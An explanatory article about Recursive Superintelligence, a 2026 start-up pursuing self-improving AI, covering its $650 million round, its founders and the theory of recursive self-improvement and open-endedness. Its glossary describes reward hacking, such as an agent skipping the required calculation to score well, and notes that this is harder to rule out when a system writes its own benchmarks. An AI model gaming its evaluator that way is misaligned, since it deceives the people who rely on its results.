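# Recursive Superintelligence: the $650 million start-up building AI that improves itself

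## What was launched in May 2026, and the ideas behind the name

Recursive Superintelligence, or Recursive, is an artificial-intelligence company with offices in San Francisco and London. On 13 May 2026, about six months after its founding, it came out of stealth and announced that it had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Richard Socher, a former head of AI research at the software company Salesforce, founded it with seven other researchers and runs it. Its announced goal is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. In its announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company said the fastest way to get there is AI that "recursively improves itself". Such a system would begin with AI research and then move on to other sciences.

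The company had no product at the time, and The Decoder noted that it had not published any concrete technical results. It had fewer than 30 employees, according to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Socher said that the technology he envisioned would take years to build, though NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* also reported his promise of consumer applications within quarters. Recursive published its first results, on three benchmarks of AI engineering, on 11 June in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026).

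So in May the investors were paying for a team and an argument. Socher's short version is that AI is code and AI can now code, so an AI system can work on its own software. GV, the venture-capital firm that co-led the funding, describes the intended result in its essay *Recursive Superintelligence* as a system that finds its own limitations, writes its own benchmarks and rewrites its own code. Socher's version is slightly oversimplified, because a trained model consists mostly of numbers set during training, which uses data and chips as well as code. Better code helps with all of that, but how much it helps is a separate question.

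The word "recursive" in the name comes from mathematics and programming, where a recursive procedure takes its own output as its next input. Ricursive Intelligence, a company with a similar name and goal, is valued at about $4 billion. The Star pointed out that the two firms are separate.

### From Good's machine to the present

The British mathematician Irving John Good made the argument behind the name in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that most later writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence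 far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition. For example, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, ends its quotation of the passage just before it. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was wrong about the date, but that does not refute his argument.

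The argument has a gap, though. A machine that out-designs every human engineer can produce a better machine once, but an explosion requires each new machine to produce a better one in turn, and each step may be harder than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, which Yampolskiy reports as the "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design further AI. If AI₀ can build a slightly more capable AI₁, and the premise holds at every stage, then by induction, after enough generations, AIₙ is superintelligent. A steady gain of 10 per cent per generation multiplies ability more than tenfold in 25 generations.

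If the premise is false, the same loop may achieve little. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster being applied to its own code. To use invented figures, the first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the second by 3 per cent, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain.

Good's contemporary John von Neumann supposed, in work published in 1966 after his death, that there is a critical level of complexity below which machines that build machines produce ever poorer ones, and above which the process can become explosive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued similarly in his 2008 blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* that a process good at improving other processes, if turned on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway. He thought steady progress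 at a human pace was very unlikely.

All of this was theory. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. The phrase stayed mostly among people who worried about the long-run dangers of AI until the middle of 2026, when it spread across social media. The occasion, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, was a report by the AI company Anthropic on how much of its code its own model, Claude, now wrote. (RSI is the usual abbreviation for recursive self-improvement.)

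### Five terms

The theory became a business plan once language models could write and run code for hours at a time. Five terms describe how the technology works, and dinner can illustrate all of them.

A *base model* is a trained language model on its own, which takes in text and produces text. Asked for a dinner menu, it writes one and stops. An *agent* is a base model together with the code and tools that let it act over many steps. With access to a grocer's website, the same model can order the ingredients, find that there are no leeks, change the recipe and order again. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call a model an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it runs only once.

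This matters for self-improvement because an agent has two parts that can be improved: the base model and the code around it, called the "harness". A person or an AI can retrain the base model, which takes a lot of computing power. Or the agent can edit the harness, which is ordinary software that people can read. Chen and colleagues regard editing the harness as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. It is also more modest than retraining, since the base model stays the same.

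An *evaluator* is the test, program or person that scores a proposed improvement. At dinner, the guests are the evaluator. For a computer program, it might be a set of automatic checks and a stopwatch. Every self-improvement loop needs an evaluator to decide which changes to keep, so Chen and colleagues include it in their definition of self-improvement.

*Reward hacking* is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the intended task. A restaurant that gives away a dessert for every five-star review will raise its rating without cooking any better. Similarly, an agent that has to make a program faster, and is judged only on the program's running time, can score well by skipping the calculation the program was meant to do.

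An *open-ended algorithm* is a search that keeps producing new and useful things, with no fixed end point. (The founders also have a formal definition.) Cookery has developed this way, as cooks borrow and alter one another's dishes and keep some of the results, without working towards a final dish. The founders' model is biological evolution, in which one species adapts, others adapt in response, and great complexity builds up over time. They want a search that keeps finding things nobody specified. The Star describes open-ended systems as software that can run for days, months or even years in pursuit of goals that researchers set, but a long run time isn't enough, because a program can run for years and find nothing new.

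### One term, several meanings

Companies that talk about recursive self-improvement do not all mean the same thing by it. Some count any feedback from AI into the making of better AI, while others require AI to do the job with full autonomy, as the Associated Press reported in September 2026 in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the term more broadly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* defines it as AI helping to develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances. Under that definition, OpenAI could report "early signs" of recursive self-improvement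 in today's systems. OpenAI calls the closed loop "full RSI" and admits that it does not know how to get there safely. It says its aim for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

The two companies were describing much the same practice. In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its new code, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given a similar figure for his own company in April, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. One company saw early signs of recursive self-improvement and the other said it had not yet arrived, but much of the difference is in how they use the term. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a loose form of it has gone on for years, with engineers using one generation of models to help write the code for the next. By that definition, Recursive raised $650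 million to do what its competitors already do, though nobody has yet achieved the stricter, closed-loop form.

Yampolskiy defines recursive self-improvement more precisely, as self-improvement that makes a system better at improving itself. A system that buys itself more memory has improved only in the ordinary sense, because it is no better at making further improvements, but one that invents a faster kind of memory might qualify. He also distinguishes direct self-improvement, in which the system makes all the changes, from indirect self-improvement, in which human scientists share the work.

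Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, sort the meanings by what the system can change, which may be its parameters (the model's internal numbers), its training data, the objective it trains on, its architecture or its overall code. Ordinary training changes only the parameters. A model that learns from its own outputs changes its data too, and one that grades itself also changes its objective. On their account, a system capable of recursive self-improvement can change all five, which they call a "currently theoretical vision". The last of their seven meanings is metaphor and rhetoric, where media and industry use the term to suggest progress with no particular mechanism in mind, and a company name could easily fall into that category.

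Chen and colleagues distinguish two types of self-improvement by whether the system can change how it is evaluated. In what they call bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external standard. Nearly all the work they surveyed is of this type, usually with people auditing the results. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the mechanism that applies it. GV describes Recursive's plan as including a system that writes its own benchmarks, which is closer to this second, much less explored type. Reward hacking is also hardest to rule out in this type, because the system helps set the test it is judged by.

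### Socher's test

According to NDTV, Socher counts a system as recursively self-improving only if it works on itself and the whole sequence of ideation (proposing a change), implementation (building it) and validation (finding out whether it works) runs automatically. He regards asking one AI to improve another as simply improvement.

Socher explained the second half on 1 July 2026 in a conference talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, which shared its title with the company's June paper. The system, he said, must have a sense of its own shortcomings and full access to everything that makes it up, from the first stage of training to the harness. It must then update all of that in its next version. He calls the first requirement "self-awareness", but he describes something closer to diagnosis, the ability to find and repair one's own weak points, which does not imply consciousness.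 His own company's system had improved the training of nanochat, a small chat model, in runs of about five minutes each. He considered this an important milestone but said it was "not actual RSI".

Work like that on nanochat is better described as *automated AI research*, in which an AI system proposes, codes, runs and judges experiments on some AI task, whether or not it changes itself. The improved nanochat never does any research, so the gain stops there. *Recursive self-improvement* is the narrower process in which a system improves itself and the improved system does the next round, so the gain can feed back, as Good's argument requires. This distinction holds even if the improved system counts as a new one. Yampolskiy observes that a system that rewrites most of its own code has arguably built a different system, and Anthropic's definition refers to a successor.

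Socher's test sets demanding requirements for autonomy and access, but none for the size of the gains. Yampolskiy's self-optimising program would nearly pass, because it works on its own code without human help, yet it stops improving after a few rounds. A company could therefore meet Socher's standard in full without producing an intelligence explosion.

Four groups disagree about whether the plan is a good one. The founders hold that open-ended self-improvement is the fastest way to superintelligence and that they can pursue it responsibly, though one of them, Jeff Clune, acknowledges "tremendous risks" in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. Their investors are betting that this team can build AI that improves itself. Sceptics see a familiar practice under a grand name, or expect shortages of data and computing power to stall it. Others think nobody should try: Anthony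 Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that it is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". The groups differ on whether each improvement speeds up the next, whether anyone can check the results as fast as the system produces them, whether a small company can keep pace with far larger laboratories, and whether its promise of safety has any substance.

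## The founders, the investors and the terms of the round

Socher first spoke publicly about Recursive in January 2026, four months before its launch. At DLD, a technology conference in Munich, he told Axios that he had started a company to work on self-improving AI, together with the people behind the past decade's most exciting research on it, but said he couldn't share much more. He spoke about it again a week later at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* reported both conversations.

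Bloomberg soon reported that Socher was in talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of roughly $4 billion, not counting the new money. The opening of its report appears in Telecomlive's *Star AI researcher's new lab in talks for $4 billion valuation*. GV and another venture-capital firm, Greycroft, were discussing whether to lead the round, which usually means negotiating the price and investing the most. StartupIntros (2026), a website that tracks start-up funding, dates the news to 23 January and prematurely lists the round as complete. Bloomberg's sources had said that the talks were still going on and the details could change.

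By April, Recursive had raised at least $500 million, according to the Financial Times' *Months-old start-up Recursive Superintelligence raises $500mn for self-teaching AI*. GV led the round, and the chipmaker Nvidia took part. The valuation was again $4 billion before the new capital. The newspaper's sources said the total could reach $1 billion because so many investors wanted to join. Recursive had about 20 staff and had not yet officially announced its existence.

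At its launch on 13 May, Recursive announced that it had raised a total of $650 million. GV and Greycroft co-led the round, and Nvidia and the venture arm of AMD, a rival chipmaker, also invested. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised Recursive on the deal, says the company raised "over $650 million" and calls the round a Series A, the usual name for a start-up's first large round after its seed funding. Series A rounds more often raise tens of millions of dollars.

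Recursive's reported valuation before the new money was about $4 billion in January, April and May, even though investors wanted more shares than the company chose to sell. So the investors were working from a figure that had been reported five months before Recursive published its first results in June.

No later round, or talks about one, had come to light by early December 2026. The largest financial news since the launch was the company's commitment in July to spend about $410 million, or 63 per cent of what it had raised, on a multi-year contract with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business (Dina, 2026, *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*). The contract has no equity component, according to Forkast, so Amazon is a supplier and not a shareholder. Amazon's announcement (2026) still gave the valuation as $4.65 billion. In October *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元*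 (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese survey of companies working on recursive self-improvement, put it at nearly $4.7 billion, which is the May figure rounded up.

We can't infer much from a flat valuation here. A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange, so their price stays the same until the company next sells some, even when the market is moving quickly. Mirendil, a rival, went from a valuation of $1 billion to talks at $5 billion within a quarter.

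### Why reports give different valuations

Press reports have valued Recursive at $4 billion, "more than" $4 billion and $4.65 billion. The figures differ mostly because only some include the new investment. A *pre-money valuation* is what a company is judged to be worth before the new investment, and a *post-money valuation* adds that investment. For Recursive, $4 billion plus $0.65 billion gives $4.65 billion. The new investors' share of the company is what they paid divided by the post-money valuation, so $0.65 billion divided by $4.65 billion, or about 14 per cent.

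The $4 billion valuation reported in April excluded the $500 million of new money. The company would therefore have been worth $4.5 billion after the investment, and the investors would have bought 11.1 per cent of it. *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (Pratty, 2026) omits this qualification, describing the round only as $500 million "at a $4bn valuation". A reader who took that as the post-money figure would wrongly conclude that the investors had bought 12.5 per cent.

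The same sum shows what was at stake in deciding how much to accept:

| New money | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | New investors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion (first sum reported in April) | $4.0 billion | $4.5 billion | 11.1% |
| $0.65 billion (announced in May) | $4.0 billion | $4.65 billion | 14.0% |
| $1.0 billion (upper figure reported in April) | $4.0 billion | $5.0 billion | 20.0% |

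Raising $650 million rather than the full $1 billion left the founders, staff and any earlier backers with about 86 per cent of the company instead of 80. That is one plausible reason for turning down the extra money, though doing so also left Recursive with $350 million less to spend on computing.

The 14 per cent is an estimate that assumes all the money bought new shares, and it would be a little higher if the round raised somewhat more than $650 million. The $4.65 billion valuation takes the price investors agreed for about one share in seven and applies it to every share. Nobody has offered that much for the whole company. Venture investors also usually buy preferred shares, which pay out before the founders' ordinary shares if the company is sold for a low price. The public announcements don't give the rights attached to the shares in this round, but if they are preferred, the remaining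 86 per cent is worth less than the $4 billion that the arithmetic suggests.

### The other investors

Recursive has named four investors in its own announcements: GV, Greycroft, Nvidia and AMD Ventures. GV belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind, so Alphabet has invested in a start-up that competes with its own laboratory. AMD lists Recursive on its portfolio page, and several smaller investors have also made their stakes public.

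DCVC, a venture-capital firm, lists Recursive in its portfolio with a first investment in 2026. Amplify Partners has also announced an investment. It had earlier backed a company run by Josh Tobin, one of Recursive's founders. South Park Commons, a San Francisco community and fund for people starting companies, lists Recursive too, but names only Tobin and Tim Shi as founders. It doesn't say when it invested or how much, so it may have invested before the main round.

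The most unusual backer is USVC, a fund from AngelList's asset-management business that is open to American investors, with a $500 minimum and no wealth requirement. USVC's *Investing in Recursive* describes the fund's stake as "investment exposure". People who buy into the fund own shares in USVC, not in Recursive. USVC holds its portfolio companies directly, through other funds or through vehicles set up for a single deal. Investors cannot sell their shares on an exchange, and the fund warns that they could lose everything they put in.

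It is less clear whether AIX Ventures, Socher's own fund, invested. Socher introduced AIX in a post in March 2022, and it has since raised a second fund of $202 million. It also holds a stake in You.com, another company Socher runs, so a stake in Recursive is plausible, but there is no public confirmation of one. The list of backers in the July announcement leaves AIX out, but this proves little because it also leaves out DCVC and Amplify. If AIX did invest, Socher was on both sides of the deal, since he runs both the fund and the company. Funds can manage such a conflict, for instance by letting an outside investor set the price, as GV and Greycroft may in effect have done here.

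### How old the company is, and where it is

Journalists and investors have given Recursive at least three different ages. In May The Star called it six months old. The Next Web put its age at four months in *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), and SiliconANGLE reported in *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) that Socher had founded it "earlier this year". USVC said it was founded "only one year ago".

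The firmest evidence of Recursive's age is a filing at Companies House, the British company register, which shows that it was incorporated in London at the end of 2025, as the Financial Times reported. Pratty, writing on 20 April, put the incorporation four months earlier, which points to late December. That would make the company between four and five months old when it launched. The Star's figure of six months would put the start in November, perhaps when the founders began working together, since people often start a company some weeks before they register it. USVC's figure of a year looks like loose rounding.

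The filing also helps to explain why Pratty called the company London-based, but a company's managers may not work where it is registered. Socher lives in San Francisco, and the day before the launch, five of the eight founders posed for a New York Times photographer at the office there. The July announcement carries a San Francisco dateline, and a World Economic Forum profile gives the headquarters as the United States. The company is therefore best described as headquartered in San Francisco, with a second office in London, where another founder, Tim Rocktäschel, is based.

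### The eight founders

The Star reported that many of the founders specialise in open-ended algorithms. Their published work suggests this is true mainly of Jeff Clune and Rocktäschel. The other six bring experience with agents, training models cheaply and turning research into products, all of which the plan needs.

**Jeff Clune**, a professor at the University of British Columbia, has worked at Uber's AI laboratory and at OpenAI. He co-authored POET, a 2019 algorithm that invents obstacle courses while training agents to cross them. Agents could transfer what they learned on one course to another, which let them solve many courses they could not learn through direct training. His later work includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. Three of his co-authors on that paper, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and Cong Lu, have followed him to Recursive, according to Amplify,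 while GV counts four.

**Tim Rocktäschel** is a professor at University College London and was until recently a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, where he worked on Genie, a model that generates interactive worlds. His most relevant research is on programs that set their own curricula. In ACCEL, one such method, a teacher program makes small edits to practice levels and keeps those on which the student program falls furthest short of what it could achieve. The levels start simple and grow harder as the student improves. A system meant to find its own weak points needs a similar method. He also worked on Rainbow Teaming, which automatically searches for prompts that make a model misbehave.

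**Josh Tobin** is the chief technology officer. He was among the first 25 people at OpenAI, then left to run Gantry, whose software helped engineers monitor and improve their models in use. He later returned to OpenAI and led Deep Research, an agent that works through long research questions online. Deep Research is the closest of the founders' earlier products to an automated researcher, although it only reads and summarises and does not run experiments.

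**Tim Shi** left a doctorate at Stanford and joined OpenAI in its early days, where he led research into AI that operates a computer. An AI system that runs its own experiments has to operate software in much the same way. He later co-founded Cresta, which sells AI for customer-service calls, and became its chief technology officer.

**Yuandong Tian** spent more than a decade at Meta, where he led ELF OpenGo, an open version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. ELF OpenGo beat top professional Go players 20–0. Tian also helped to develop GaLore, which reduces the memory needed to train language models enough that a seven-billion-parameter model can be trained on a consumer graphics card. Recursive now wants machines to find gains of this kind. USVC writes that one of the founders "ran" Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, presumably meaning Tian,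 but The Next Web describes him as a research scientist director there.

**Alexey Dosovitskiy** co-invented the Vision Transformer, published in 2020. Until then, researchers had mostly built image-recognition systems around convolutions, which assume that nearby pixels belong together. The Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them much as a language model treats words. When trained on enough data, it matched or beat the specialised designs while using substantially less computing. Recursive's argument relies on the same pattern of replacing hand-designed parts with methods that learn more for themselves.

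**Richard Socher** took his doctorate at Stanford, where he worked on teaching machines to use the structure of a sentence, so that they could tell "isn't bad" from "bad". He founded MetaMind, which Salesforce bought in 2016, and was chief scientist at Salesforce for several years. In 2018 he and three colleagues trained one model on ten language tasks, from translation to summarising, by phrasing every task as a question. People now direct base models to do almost anything in a similar way.

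**Caiming Xiong** joined MetaMind as a senior researcher in 2014 and then spent about a decade at Salesforce, where he led applied research and turned it into product features. He also co-wrote the 2018 paper that Amplify credits with inventing prompt engineering, the craft of wording instructions to a model. That credit is generous, because the paper's model mostly performed tasks it had been trained on, while prompt engineering usually means getting an already trained model to do new tasks.

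Much of this biographical detail comes from firms that invested in the company and benefit from praising its founders. Still, the founders' papers are public and other researchers have used them widely, so their talent is not really in dispute. Their careers don't show whether people who are good at AI research are also good at building a machine to do it for them. Clune has the longest record on that problem, but his results came from academic projects much smaller than what Recursive proposes.

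### Peter Norvig, and Socher's other jobs

Peter Norvig is not one of the founders, though press coverage often mentions him alongside them. GV's list of Socher's seven co-founders does not include him. The Star reported that Recursive had hired him, and The Next Web calls him an adviser. He was a director of research at Google and co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which has been a standard university textbook for three decades.

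Socher has at least two other commitments, You.com and AIX Ventures. He was chief executive of You.com when Recursive launched. You.com sells software that AI models use to search the web, and investors valued it at $1.5 billion in 2025. Investors generally want a start-up's chief executive to work on nothing else, but Recursive's investors put in $650 million even though Socher was already running another company. The Star mentioned the You.com post only in passing and did not say how he divides his time.

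Two other founders, Rocktäschel and Clune, have second posts as professors, which is common in AI companies and easier to combine with research than a second company would be. South Park Commons still describes Shi as Cresta's chief technology officer, but its profiles are probably out of date, since it also describes Tobin as an employee of OpenAI.

Tobin is in charge of technology and six other experienced researchers are co-founders, so the company can do a good deal when Socher is absent. He told TechCrunch in July, as Dina reported, that Recursive cares "less about headcount and more about agent count". If the agents come to do most of the research, his hours will matter less. For now, as The Star pointed out, people like Socher still have to come up with the new ideas.

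## The founders' case for open-ended self-improvement

Socher's remark that AI is code and AI can now code is the newest part of an older argument. His co-founders Clune and Rocktäschel made most of it in academic papers before the company existed. At its strongest, it goes like this:

1. Evolution, a simple process with no designer, produced human intelligence by building on a growing store of earlier discoveries. Human culture then did the same with tools and ideas, and did it much faster. So a search of this kind can produce intelligence.
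2. In machine learning, parts that people design by hand keep giving way to parts that the system learns, once there is enough data and compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems).
3. AI systems are largely code, and AI can now write code and run experiments with it for hours at a time.
4. People can therefore hand the design of AI over to an automatic search. If the search is open-ended, it won't stop at a goal that somebody chose in advance, and each better AI can carry out the next round.

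This is an argument that the plan can work. Recursive also claims in its announcement that the plan is the fastest path to superintelligence, and supporting that claim requires a comparison with other paths.

### What evolution proves

Clune (2019) argued in *AI-GAs* that learning as much as possible automatically is the only approach to general AI (AI roughly as smart as people, or smarter) that is certain to work, because it has already worked. He called Darwinian evolution an existence proof, since this remarkably unintelligent algorithm, given the right conditions, produced the human mind from the simplest replicators.

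Evolution is more than an analogy here, because it did produce intelligence. But it took about three and a half billion years and, as Clune acknowledged, an unfathomable amount of computation. He left open how to copy what made evolution succeed with a feasible amount of computation.

The best answer so far is in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper that Rocktäschel co-wrote. Biological mutations are random, and most of those that have an effect are harmful. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing can propose sensible changes and identify results that people would find interesting. A search guided by such a model should waste far fewer attempts.

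This makes the plan much more plausible but less like evolution. Unlike evolution, which started with nothing, this search starts with the written record of human thought and may inherit its blind spots. Evolution is an existence proof only for a blind search lasting billions of years. It doesn't show whether a guided search can do the same in a few years.

Clune concluded from evolution that the search would need extraordinary amounts of compute. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* instead presents human cognition as the product of open-ended evolution under strict constraints, and uses this to argue against brute force. Both have a point. Evolution is a poor guide to how much compute a company needs, because a single brain uses few resources but the process that produced brains used a great many.

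Clune gives two reasons to make a search open-ended. The first is that a score may not help in choosing between candidates. In an example he borrows from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, someone tries to breed intelligence from bacteria by keeping those that do best on IQ tests, but every bacterium scores zero. The second is that a score can reward changes that lead to a dead end. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster and faster would not have produced the microwave oven, because the oven came out of work on radar. Open-ended algorithms therefore keep an *archive* of earlier solutions and pick new starting points from it, including some that don't yet look useful.

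In his July talk, Socher extended the comparison to science, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper. Scientists propose theories (variation), test them (selection), and provisionally accept the ones that survive. The comparison is looser here, because an organism that can't survive dies without anyone designing a test for it, while a bad theory can last for decades if nobody thinks of the right experiment. An automated scientist therefore needs a good evaluator.

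### Clune's three pillars

In 2019 Clune contrasted two ways to build general AI. Most researchers were following what he called the manual approach, in which people discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then work out how to combine them. He listed dozens of candidates, from attention mechanisms to methods of planning, and thought that putting them together might take something like the Apollo programme. His alternative was an *AI-generating algorithm*, which would learn all of this for itself. It rests on three pillars:

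- **Learned architectures.** An algorithm searches for the layout of a neural network, a job that people usually do.
- **Learned learning algorithms.** An outer training process makes a network better at picking up new tasks, so that the network learns how to learn.
- **Generated learning environments.** The system creates its own training tasks and presents them in a helpful order, as a school curriculum does.

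Clune considered generating environments the hardest of these and the least studied. An agent's environment limits what it can learn, and no amount of playing Go against itself will teach a program to drive or write poetry. POET, the obstacle-course algorithm he had just co-written, was a first attempt at the problem.

The case for trusting learned parts over designed ones rests on the history of the field. Early researchers tried to program computer vision by hand, which worked badly. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm decide how to combine them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power to let the algorithm learn the entire system, which worked better and transferred more easily to new tasks. Socher saw the same shift in language processing, where systems that learned from raw text replaced those built on linguists' rules. The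 computer scientist Richard Sutton named this pattern the "bitter lesson" in 2019. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* states it as a rule that handmade methods always eventually lose to methods that scale.

This is real evidence from several fields, but applying it to AI research is still an extrapolation, because the earlier successes came on tasks with plenty of examples and a clear score. The closest test so far has had mixed results. When Clune wrote, architectures found by automatic search held the records on two standard image benchmarks, and he expected such searches to replace hand design over the following years and decades. A year later, his future co-founder Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the Vision Transformer. It only partly fits the trend, because people designed it, though it relied less on built-in assumptions about images. In July 2026, Socher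 said that the unified architecture many researchers now work on still involves a lot of manual processes.

The bitter lesson also supports a rival plan, which is to keep making ordinary models bigger. The Algorithmic Bridge credits scale as the main reason for OpenAI's progress from GPT-2, which could string words together, to GPT-6, which could handle Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Hughes and colleagues predicted in 2024 that improvement from scaling alone, on data the model passively receives, would soon level off. Progress has not levelled off, but it doesn't clearly support either side, because laboratories now also train their models heavily by trial and error, which Hughes and colleagues had listed as one route to open-endedness.

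Clune thought AI-generating algorithms were more likely than the manual approach to reach general AI first, but said he was highly uncertain. He also expected the manual approach to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term, as it has. Recursive plans to combine the two by starting with language models that people designed and then handing more of the design work to AI. That is probably sensible, though it means the company depends on the manual approach it hopes to overtake.

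### How much of the work AI can already do

The claim that AI can now code has the most direct support, and without that ability the company would have had little to sell in 2026. Socher said in July that AI had been able to code over long stretches for only six to eight months, roughly as long as his company had existed. Besides the coding figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, there is now some evidence about whole research tasks. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision.

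Designing AI also involves deciding what is worth trying, and here there is much less to go on. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also consider it unclear how much AI is speeding up the research, because the laboratories don't report this systematically. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI before joining OpenAI, made a similar point to the magazine Der Spiegel. People still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, he told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*

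In Socher's terms, AI is well advanced at implementing ideas but not at choosing them. Agents that rewrite their own code, including one that Clune helped develop, are the first experiments in combining the two.

### What "open-ended" means

Hughes and colleagues define a system as open-ended for an observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer.

To make this precise, they consider a system S that produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. An artifact could be a design, a way of playing a game or a scientific paper. An observer O uses all the artifacts up to time t to predict a later one, X_T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong the prediction is, and E is the average over anything random in the system.

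*Novelty* means that for every t, and every T later than t, there is some T′ later still for which

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

So if the observer stops learning at any point, something harder to predict always lies further ahead.

*Learnability* means that for every T, and any two earlier times t and t′ with t before t′,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

So the more the observer has seen, the easier any given future artifact is to predict.

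Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student reading another laboratory's papers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after ten papers the student's expected error is 4 in predicting the twentieth paper and 7 in predicting the thirtieth. The later paper is more surprising, as novelty requires. Reading five more papers then lowers the error for the twentieth to 3, and learnability requires this kind of improvement. Both patterns have to continue throughout the sequence.

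AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, passes the test when the observer is a human expert. The artifacts are the successive versions of its strategy during training. They are novel because they include winning moves that professionals would have thought improbable, and learnable because experts who study them play better against the program. Later versions still beat those experts.

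Random noise on a television screen is not open-ended. An observer can learn that every shade is equally likely, but then there is nothing more to discover, and the thousandth frame is no harder to predict than the hundredth. Switching the television at intervals to a new, arbitrary kind of noise makes it surprising again but no longer learnable, because the earlier kinds of noise don't help the observer predict the next one.

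A program that plays a solved game isn't open-ended either. Nobody has solved Go, but Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows the perfect strategy and watches AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, as it trains. The oracle judges each version by how well it would do against perfect play, and never sees anything new. The same kind of program can therefore be open-ended for a human expert but not for the oracle.

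Three consequences of the definition matter for Recursive. One is that existing systems eventually stop producing anything new. Go has a best strategy, so even AlphaGo must eventually stop surprising people. AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues call such systems finitely open-ended. Nobody has yet built a general system capable of the "endless innovation" in Recursive's announcement.

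The definition also leaves out usefulness, except through the observer's choice of what to predict. A search through all of mathematics could produce obscure theorems for ever. People would have to steer it towards results they want, and Hughes and colleagues describe doing this without making the search less open-ended as an open problem. A superintelligence could also easily get so far ahead that people can no longer learn from its work, and it would then stop being open-ended for them.

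Hughes and colleagues also argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, because it would have to discover things beyond what people know. Even if they are right about the finished system, it doesn't follow that an open-ended search is the best way to build it.

Press descriptions are usually looser than the formal definition. Schlak describes an open-ended algorithm as one that seeks out ever harder problems and learns from each of them. That is close to Clune's idea of a system that generates its own training tasks, but the formal definition requires the observer to keep learning, and the problems needn't get harder. NDTV explains the idea through organisms that adapt to one another, but open-endedness can also arise without such adaptation, as in the example of the student's stack of papers.

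Socher is partly responsible for the confusion over open-endedness. When Brandom (2026), in *What happens when AI starts building itself?*, asked whether the term had a specific technical meaning, Socher said it did but gave examples rather than a definition. One example was Genie 3, a version of Rocktäschel's world-generating model, which may not pass Rocktäschel's own test. His paper with Hughes classes models trained on a fixed set of data as not open-ended, at least for an observer who can model that data. It treats an earlier Genie as a possible source of practice worlds for another system that would be open-ended.

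### The Eureka machine

AI research is only the first subject the founders want to automate. Their reason for going further comes from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. Socher cited Lem's prediction that a lack of people would halt the exponential growth of science. As science widens, fewer researchers are left to work on each part. According to The Decoder, Rocktäschel uses a related idea of Lem's, the "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with it or fit it together. A large number of AI agents that read everything could help with both the shortage of researchers and the limit on what they can absorb.

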